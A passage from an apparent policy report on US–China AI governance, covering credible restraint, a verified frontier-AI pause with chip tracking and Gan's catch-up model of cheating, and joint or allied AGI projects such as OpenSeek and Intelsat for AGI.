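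Patell and Guest admit that all three ideas are far outside current policy. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much of its sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

### How Chinese observers see American companies

Most of these measures bind the US government, but private companies build the AI. Patell and Guest reply that the government can buy what the companies make, and that rivals may treat private developers as arms of the state anyway.

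Their main evidence is the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo. Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* traces this reaction through more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. After AlphaGo's release in 2016, the Chinese military published significantly more on military AI than the study's statistical comparison suggests it otherwise would have. Xiao concludes that the military's writers judged American AI power by what DeepMind could do, but this doesn't show that they thought Washington could give the company orders.

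Chinese officials have since said something closer to that. In March 2026, reporters asked about talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on using AI to find weaknesses in China's power grids. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman replied that Washington asks major technology companies to "directly serve" its geopolitical and military aims (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026)).

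The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthened this view. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* found Chinese commentators arguing that a company may choose whether to do defence work but can't dictate how an army uses its technology. Some turned an old American complaint back on the US, asking why anyone should trust AI that a government can commandeer. Much of this was propaganda for Chinese readers, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

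Other Chinese writers did see a difference between the company and the state. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a column that said Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions" because the company fears powerful AI in anyone's hands. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by a private laboratory. If they do, private ownership already reassures them somewhat, and nationalisation would remove that reassurance.

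### Which measures need state control

A promise about AI systems has to cover every American developer, since a single exempt company could build the system that China fears. The government therefore needs power over the companies to offer foreclosure guarantees, a sovereignty rule in all model specifications or a large deposit of chips. A licensing law could give it that power without state ownership. Nationalisation would add little to active shields, secrecy reform or war powers, because these concern armed forces that the government already commands.

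Independent companies are more useful against the type shift problem. If the president controls the laboratory, the army and the rules for both, a single election can put all three under a more aggressive leader. If the developer is independent, that leader also has to overcome its owners and staff, who can refuse to cooperate, resign or go to the press, and may have to win in court. Congress is a further check because its members face election on different dates.

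The Anthropic dispute shows how weak some of these checks are. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI quickly signed its own contract. A company's refusal restrains a government only if every capable competitor refuses too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, neither law that Hegseth cited let him order others to stop doing business with Anthropic, but several defence contractors had begun switching suppliers anyway. The main court rulings came months later. Courts that slow could perhaps stop a government from removing a model's limits over several months, but not from carrying out an attack in an afternoon.

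The two obstacles therefore favour different arrangements. Only a government that can bind every developer can offer a penalty or guarantee large enough to survive a power shift, but guarding against a change of leaders requires people whom that government can't easily command. The United States would get some of both from a law that sets the limits for all developers and leaves private companies and courts able to resist a breach.

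China would find it harder than the United States to reassure its rivals if it led in AI. Its courts and legislature answer to the Communist Party, so they could not credibly restrain the Party's leaders. One Taiwanese forum user quoted by ChinaTalk asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare tell the Chinese army how it may use his models. Beijing would have to rely more on penalties that foreigners could impose, such as cutting off its access to chips held abroad.

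### Certain dominance and realistic doubt

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if China is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Convincing China might take both a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. But they expect Chinese leaders to be much less certain, and so to need less reassurance.

In the earlier example, China attacks if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of domination. If it is certain that the United States will have decisive AI, it needs to be at least 90 per cent confident of American restraint to hold off. But if it sees a 40 per cent chance that decisive AI is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, the chance of the United States having it is 20 per cent. China will then hold off if it is at least 50 per cent confident of restraint.

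China would need even less reassurance if war were more destructive. If its losses from attacking were 100 instead of 20, it would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of domination, and in the uncertain case it would wait even if it expected the worst of Washington. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up within ten years, they may only need to believe the American promise of restraint until then.

### Promises or a balance of capabilities

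In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose preserving a balance of capabilities through threats of sabotage instead of relying on promises. They argue that a state could see a rival's bid for dominance as an act of war. They also expect deterrence to lead to verified agreements, because states will accept inspection only when they have a strong reason to.

A balance of capabilities has an advantage over a promise because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. If neither side can dominate the other, there is no prospect of dominance that could come to outweigh the penalty for breaking a promise. But the leading state would have to give up its lead or let its rival take it away, and a balance that rests on threats of sabotage could itself lead to war. Patell and Guest claim only that restraint deserves comparison with the other strategies, not that it is better.

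The two approaches can also overlap. Researchers have proposed chips with built-in limits on how their owners can use them, though these might take several years to develop. A state that accepted such limits could have very powerful AI but be unable to turn it into weapons. Patell and Guest note that one could call this either restraint or a balance of power.

Mazarr thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he treats formal pledges as a base for further measures. Under his proposal, both countries would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and would protect their ability to retaliate.

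This combination seems stronger than promises alone, because retaliation is a penalty for breaking them. In the earlier example, dominance was worth 600 and the penalty for breaking a promise was only 100. A one-in-three chance of nuclear retaliation that did 2,000 of damage would add an expected loss of about 667, more than dominance was worth. China would control this penalty itself, and the damage would not become trivial as the American economy grew.

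## A verified US–China pause on frontier AI

A country that unilaterally stops developing frontier AI risks falling behind a rival that continues. If the United States and China paused together, each could keep its position while researchers worked on safety. But each would want to know that it could detect cheating by the other in time to respond.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft 15-article treaty that would stop both countries from building more capable general AI until they could do so safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues admitted that neither government was worried enough to sign it. The draft is still useful because it turns the idea of a pause into rules that a company or an army would have to follow.

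### Who would decide

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement and act only by consensus. A technical body would count chips, check training and propose changes to the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit immediately, but only for 30 days.

Other countries would join without a vote unless the two founders admitted them to the Council. Their participation would still matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

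The consensus rule seriously weakens challenge inspections. A country that suspected a secret project could request an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused country no such veto. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but an innocent government might still do it to protect military secrets at the site.

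The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries, and neither country could interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

Each government would be responsible for compliance by everyone in its territory, so the treaty would apply to private developers as fully as to state laboratories. Governments would not have to own any chips, and large data centres could stay privately owned as long as they admitted inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to an inspected site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

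### Finding the chips

The draft covers any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia model widely used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring all such clusters into declared sites and submit a register of their location, type and number. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

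Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print them. But China is building its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more factories to watch.

Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

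*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret buildings. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips at declared sites and installing cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. Chips could also report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, but engineers would first have to make them much harder to tamper with.

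The United States could begin without a treaty by building a national chip registry, as Marsh proposes. The registry would draw on intelligence about foreign data centres and the government's existing powers to demand information from American companies. Officials could later compare it with a Chinese registry. Marsh suggests limiting the first deal to openness about AI progress and mutual checks on large data centres.

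### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft limits training by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than some leading models needed in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

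One way to check a data centre is to account for all its computing time. The operator records what every chip did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to see whether the records are accurate. The site passes if the unexplained computing time is too little for a banned training run.

The draft's own figures imply that inspectors would have to account for nearly all the computing time in a large data centre. A banned run takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s (16 chips running for two years). A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 12,000 a day would be enough for a banned run in just over three weeks. To rule one out for a year, they would have to account for about 99.7 per cent.

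To repeat the work, inspectors would also need a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Neither government would send its code to a computer that the other might have bugged.

A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training spreads one job across many chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while running a finished model for users (inference) requires them to exchange much less. Slow connections would let a data centre keep serving customers but make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, along with physical access for inspectors.

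More automatic methods are further off. Engineers could attach a secure processor to each chip to check its computations without revealing their contents. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which technicians could fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to build chips that could resist covert tampering by a capable government.

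Until these tools exist, inspectors would have to be on site. Under the draft, a data centre would have to switch off its chips if nobody could verify what they were doing. Marsh expects AI companies to lobby hard against any deal that shuts down their main source of revenue. The post therefore proposes public funding for equipment that restricts a data centre to inference on approved models, and a few thousand vetted people to install and audit it.

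Governments may also want to test each other's models. Secure hardware could help show that the tested model is the one in use, without revealing its weights. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state, and the tests are still unreliable.

### Limiting research

A cap on computing power would become less effective over time if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could perform in roughly nine days.

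The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into faster AI chips. It allows work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. The technical body would decide which projects the ban covers, and would have to keep revising where the boundary lies.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help verify such a ban. Monitoring chips is not enough, because about half of the new techniques behind two leading models came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need bigger clusters, which inspectors could monitor.

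Inspectors would therefore also have to monitor researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers using existing methods. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Foreign auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, much as American nuclear inspectors have worked inside power stations since 1978.

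AI could help inspectors by reviewing a company's code and reporting only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. But the inspectors would need proof that the AI had received all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it. Scher also estimates that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

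The 2025 draft treated that summer's AI systems as too weak to do much AI research themselves, which made it less urgent to check how people used finished models. Scher now expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need few human experts, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

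Secret data centres would then be the greatest danger, because a project could do most of its research there without outside help. Scher names a covert state programme, skilled at security and perhaps unknown to the inspectors, as one of the three main threats to such a ban. The other two are established AI companies, which mostly obey the law, and small groups of independent researchers with few resources.

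### How the type of site would affect inspection

Scher and colleagues allow lighter inspection at sites sensitive for national security, which might mean more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. The draft does not treat state-owned sites differently from private ones, so the comparison below is an inference from how the methods work.

| Task | Company site | State civilian site | Site shared with military or intelligence work |
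|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Suppliers, investors and electricity companies have records that can confirm the count | Budgets and purchase records can confirm it if the government releases them | The government may classify the number and location of the chips |
| Inspecting the building | The owner mainly fears losing trade secrets | The government has little to hide if the work really is civilian | Inspectors might learn what the armed forces can do, or where to attack |
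| Checking training | Inspectors can repeat sample jobs if they protect customers' data | Jobs may be simpler to check, but the government being inspected keeps the records | Repeating a secret job would reveal it |
| Checking research | Staff can resign, change employers or talk to reporters | Staff may depend on the state for their careers | Staff may go to prison for discussing their work |

Managed access, which lets chemical plants conceal unrelated secrets during an inspection, could solve many of the problems at company sites. A state-run civilian site could be just as open to inspectors if foreign governments believed it was civilian.

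The transparency–security trade-off is most severe at sites that also do military work. One compromise is to keep inspectors outside and let them measure electricity use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements alone could distinguish permitted work from banned work if a government was trying to hide the difference. Checks could therefore be weakest at the most sensitive sites. Moving military computing out of the data centres used for frontier training would help more than changing who owned them.

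### Plan A: a pause at the level of top human experts

Under Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in data centres the inspectors have audited.

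The plan depends on a joint system of regulation, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. Its goal, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), is for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to develop AI slowly and safely, rather than for a single national project to do so. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, people would use the extra decade to learn how to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, to spread the power of AI widely, and to keep the arrangement reversible.

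A government could want a pause without believing that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, an idea that people who want faster AI progress dismiss, according to Semafor. The government might think a catastrophe is merely possible, or mainly fear what its rival would do with superintelligence.

Plan A would be harder to verify than the 2025 draft in one way, because it lets AI become much more capable before the pause. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, since inspectors would otherwise have to monitor how everyone used existing models as well as the training of new ones. By 2035 in Plan A, every data centre running the best permitted model could do the work of thousands of expert AI researchers. But Plan A also gives the two countries six years between the deal and the pause to build and test inspection tools, many of which do not yet exist.

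### How long a cheat would need to catch up

Even perfect detection would be useless if it came too late. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower, in which the follower secretly resumes development while the leader waits. In slightly simplified notation, the follower's progress is:

dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − B, 0)

B is the follower's capability and F is the leader's. On this scale, 0 means AI can automate the engineering work of AI research, and 1 means it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts just below 0.

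The equation adds two sources of progress. The first is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as the follower gets more computing power. The function φ speeds it up further as better AI helps with the work. The second is diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas to the follower through publications, staff who change jobs, or theft. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and stops when the follower catches up.

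Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the follower's initial speed suggests. Suppose the follower is 10 points behind, gains 0.4 points a month from its own research, and closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. At first it gains 1.4 points a month, which would close the gap in about seven months if it kept up that speed. But once the gap has shrunk to 2 points, diffusion adds only 0.2 points a month. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, catching up takes about twelve and a half months.

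In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Diffusion provides about 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first.

The time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, even if both countries obey the rules until then, because both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 faces the same gap with far more computing power, so it needs only 5.74 months to close it. The leader would see that its lead was unchanged and could easily miss how much less time it had to respond.

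### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time, and 0.6 if it keeps pausing while the other cheats. If a country catches the other cheating in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0, as in a race.

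Successful cheating is worth 2.2 more than a race, and an honest pause is worth 1.5 more. Cheating therefore has no advantage over an honest pause once the chance of detecting it in time is at least 1 − 1.5/2.2, or about 32 per cent. Because detection is probabilistic, a shorter response window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32 per cent.

Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because beyond that it would do better to race. At the example's prices, the most monitoring that both will accept takes 6.89 months to reach a 32 per cent chance of detection. The deal fails if the follower can catch up in less than this period, which Gan calls the critical window.

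| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than a race, worth 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The two countries would cooperate until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that a country that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted anyway. Doubling the cost rules out a deal from the start.

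Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader is slow to restart after discovering the cheating. It lasts only until month 14.8 with a one-month delay and until month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

The two countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that too. This would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both would have less to gain from cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring. In the example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

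The calibration is illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of values that governments place on each outcome. The model is more useful for showing which changes would lengthen or shorten a pause.

Some of its assumptions favour the agreement. A 32 per cent chance of detection deters a government that weighs gains and losses, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring both sides would pay for gives only a 49 per cent chance of detecting a breakout in time. A country that thought a rival's successful breakout would end its independence might not accept those odds.

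The leader must also be willing to restart development if the other side cheats. Gan's example puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 per cent, but the scenario behind the calibration puts it at about 80 per cent. At that level the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to respond would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation would then last only until month 10.4. The more dangerous both sides think a race is, the more they want a pause, but the less they can rely on the threat that enforces it.

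The model may also overstate how fragile the deal is, because it assumes the follower wins a decisive prize once it overtakes the paused leader. In the main example, a leader that stayed paused for all 36 months would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Governments can also choose whether computing power keeps growing. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up enough for a quick breakout. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing. A production cap might therefore do more for a long pause than extra inspectors, although it would hurt chipmakers and everyone who wanted to use existing AI more widely.

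### Why near-equals have less time

Gan finds that equal rivals would have less time than unequal ones to respond to cheating on a pause. A pause might nonetheless seem easier between equals, since neither would have to accept second place.

A follower with little computing power relies on the leader's ideas, so its progress slows as the gap closes, while a follower with more computing power relies more on its own research, which does not slow in this way. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a follower that made all of its 1.4 points a month through its own research would close the 10-point gap in about seven months instead of twelve and a half.

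The same thing happens in Gan's full model. If diffusion provides 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 per cent, the catch-up time at the start falls from 12 months to 7.6, and cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. A follower that is six months behind and has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the example's prices. At half those prices, the two countries could at least start cooperating.

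If the two countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats takes the lead on the first day. The other country then has time to respond only if a small lead is not enough to win. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if winning requires a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, but no deal is possible if six months is enough.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to the gap in Gan's example. A pause would be harder to sustain if China gained much more computing power, even if its models stayed seven months behind. American limits on chip sales to China could therefore help sustain a pause, as well as help the US in a race. In the model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5.

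Chinese negotiators would hardly welcome a deal that depended on their country staying behind. They could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to American models or a promise of equal status when the pause ended.

### What state ownership would change

Gan's model does not include state ownership, so the effects of ownership have to be inferred. The clearest potential benefit is better security. If the US government took over the leading laboratories and protected them like weapons sites, fewer ideas would reach China. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

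But tighter security would also make inspection more expensive, and the critical window grows in proportion to the cost of monitoring. A 42 per cent increase in that cost would lengthen the window by 2.9 months, cancelling the benefit at the start of the pause. Vetting inspectors, escorting them and building equipment that reveals only what they need to verify could easily add that much.

Better American security would also do nothing to help China respond to American cheating. In the main example, Gan assumes that China would have 12 months to respond. On that assumption, a rise of more than about 74 per cent in the cost of monitoring would prevent any deal, however few ideas leaked. Chinese secrecy would bring even less benefit, because in the model ideas flow only from the leader to the follower. Moving China's AI work onto military sites would make inspection harder without slowing anyone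 down.

These sums probably understate the burden of secrecy, because Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets. That danger may not matter much at a commercial data centre, but at a site shared with an intelligence agency it could decide whether a government signs.

State ownership might also change how much leaders want to win. Gan sets the value of sole control of the technology at 4. If running the AI programme directly led both governments to raise this to 5, then by Gan's formulas the critical window would grow from 6.89 months to about 8.1, and cooperation would end around month 14 instead of month 18.9. State ownership could have the opposite effect if it removed shareholders who wanted to race for profit, but it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

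If the other country cheated on the pause, a government that owned its developers could order them to restart without negotiating with them, and saving even a month would help. This advantage is probably small, though, because most companies would be eager to resume work. Delays are more likely to come from officials arguing over whether the evidence was good enough.

Neither the 2025 draft nor Plan A depends on state ownership, since a licensing law could give governments the powers that both require.

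### How a pause would end

A pause also needs a way to end. Finke reviewed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Finke proposes that the pause initially last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end.

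Finke leaves the conditions for ending the pause until later because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but it wouldn't show whether AI had become safe, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the risk, but governments might not accept its verdict. A few years without serious accidents would be some evidence that existing systems are safe, but not that stronger ones would be.

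Safety tests can also mislead. Finke describes one system that testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

A member could leave Finke's agreement early with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement might start to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would be free to resume work by the time a newcomer's data centre was ready. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

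The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would make leaving much harder. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or disable them. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other members could sabotage or attack its data centres, and members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

These terms might restrain a small country, but a treaty would be unlikely to make the United States or China surrender its chips. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. Under Finke's assumption that no such switches exist, a great power would stay in the treaty mainly to protect its reputation.

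Both Finke's initial term and the pause in Plan A last five years, far longer than cooperation survives in Gan's main example. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. A series of shorter pauses might work better than a single long one, provided that at each renewal the two countries took account of how many chips they had added.

Private ownership might make US withdrawal from the 2025 draft treaty slightly less likely. American companies could keep earning money from existing models during the pause, but would lose their chips if the government withdrew. They would therefore have a reason to lobby for staying in, unless they expected to earn more from a new race. A state-owned developer would have no independent shareholders to object to withdrawal.

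## Joint and multinational AI projects

A joint project would let the United States and China both keep developing frontier AI, whereas a pause would require them to stop and monitor each other. The theory is that a country has less to fear from a system it partly owns. American advisers had a similar hope for atomic energy in 1946. Proposals for joint AI projects differ most on whether China should be a member from the start.

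### OpenSeek

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. They use OpenAI and DeepSeek as their example and call the merged lab OpenSeek.

They prefer this to disarmament because a government that gives up missiles can spend the money on something more useful, while one that gives up frontier AI also loses its medical and economic benefits. This argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause, which only postpones those benefits.

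Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading state could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its best model. But a promise to share isn't credible by itself, because a state could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory would solve this problem if it were the best in the world, since both countries would then know they had the strongest AI.

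Both governments would put their AI funding into OpenSeek. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with the same model as its rival but a ten-thousandth of the chips could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

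An equal split of chips might be the hardest part to negotiate. If the United States had 75 of every 100 chips and China had 25, the United States would have to give China 25 of its chips or let China buy 50 more. The United States has generally restricted such sales. Inspectors would also have to count every large cluster in both countries, as they would under a pause, because either side could run the shared model on undeclared chips.

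Goldstein and Salib do not say who would hold the weights, how the partners would vote or what would happen if one left. Equal votes would give each country a veto, so a dispute over whether a new model was safe could halt the laboratory's work.

Neither government has come close to agreeing to anything like this. In September 2026, Elon Musk called for American and Chinese labs to cooperate, but experts thought a sweeping deal unlikely (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). Later that month, the two governments agreed to a dialogue and a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

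### Two designs for an allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024; online July 2025), Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because the risk of spying is too high. The paper instead describes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies.

The proposed project is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allies receive access according to what they pay. The United States would make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. Belfield ranks this design as more legitimate, safer and more peaceful than private or purely national projects, but less feasible than either.

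Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the allies more power. It includes a draft treaty for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, named after the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later.

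Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would split 15 per cent. Later members could buy up to 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member.

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

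China would get little power from joining. Even if it bought the whole 23 per cent, it would not have the one-third of votes needed to block a major decision.

The allies' protection also has a gap. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. Only a requirement for the founders' separate approval would then restrain it, and the draft treaty omits that requirement.

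| | OpenSeek | Belfield's partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Custody left open | Held centrally, perhaps with copies at licensed bodies in member states | The organisation owns them, and each founder holds part of an encrypted copy |
| Votes | Left open | The United States decides after consulting allies | By share, with 52% for the United States |
| Use | Each country has its own version | Members use the models over the internet or through licensed bodies | Members, with restricted access for others in good standing |
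| Compute | Chips for running models split about equally | In the United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding states |
| Leaving | Left open | Allies may withdraw | No exit terms, but a state that trains alone loses AI trade and other benefits |

### How long Intelsat's bargain lasted

The original Intelsat gives some reason to think allies would accept American leadership, but less reason to think the terms would last. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5 per cent.

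Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent from other members, which meant winning some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. The network reached every continent by 1969.

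European governments accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. They correctly expected the American technological lead to shrink. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001, when the Cold War was over and rich countries had lost interest in supporting it.

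The promise to renegotiate would be less reliable for AI. Forethought's draft postpones the permanent terms until five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the United States might be far stronger than its partners and have no reason to give up votes, so allies would face a commitment problem too. The partners would do better to insist on permanent limits before AGI arrives, while the United States still needs their chip-making equipment.

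### When a partner leaves with the weights

Suppose two countries run a joint laboratory with 1 million chips, half in each country. Training their next model would take 6 million chip-months, or six months on all the chips. One partner leaves with a copy of the current weights and the 500,000 chips on its territory. It has also secretly built a cluster of another 500,000 chips.

The departing country can finish the next model in six months, while its former partner, with only 500,000 chips, needs 12. Suppose that without a copy of the weights, the departing country would first have to spend 4 million chip-months rebuilding the current model. Its former partner still has the weights and working chips.

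| Safeguard | Months the departing country needs | Months its former partner needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 |
| It cannot take the weights | 10 | 12 |
| Its 500,000 project chips stop working | 12 | 12 |
| Both | 20 | 12 |

Protecting the weights is not enough here, because the departing country has twice as many chips and still finishes first. Disabling its project chips removes the advantage, and so would finding and closing the secret cluster before the country left. The result depends on how much computing it takes to rebuild the old model. If rebuilding took 6 million chip-months, protecting the weights would work as well as disabling the chips. But a new model usually takes more computing than the one before it, so rebuilding the old one should normally take less.

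Forethought would protect the weights by giving each founder one part of an encrypted copy, so that unlocking it would require at least two-thirds of the founders. This works best for a model in storage, because chips need the weights in usable form to run the model, and a government whose soldiers controlled the data centre might be able to extract them.

Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every partner had approved it, and others that would slow down or stop unless a partner kept renewing their permission. Engineers still have to develop these features for the most advanced chips. The rules would also need to cancel the approval rights of any partner that left, since it could otherwise freeze the chips of the countries that stayed.

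Forethought also proposes kill switches that the leaders of all the founding states could use. These could shut down a data centre but not erase a copy of the model stored elsewhere.

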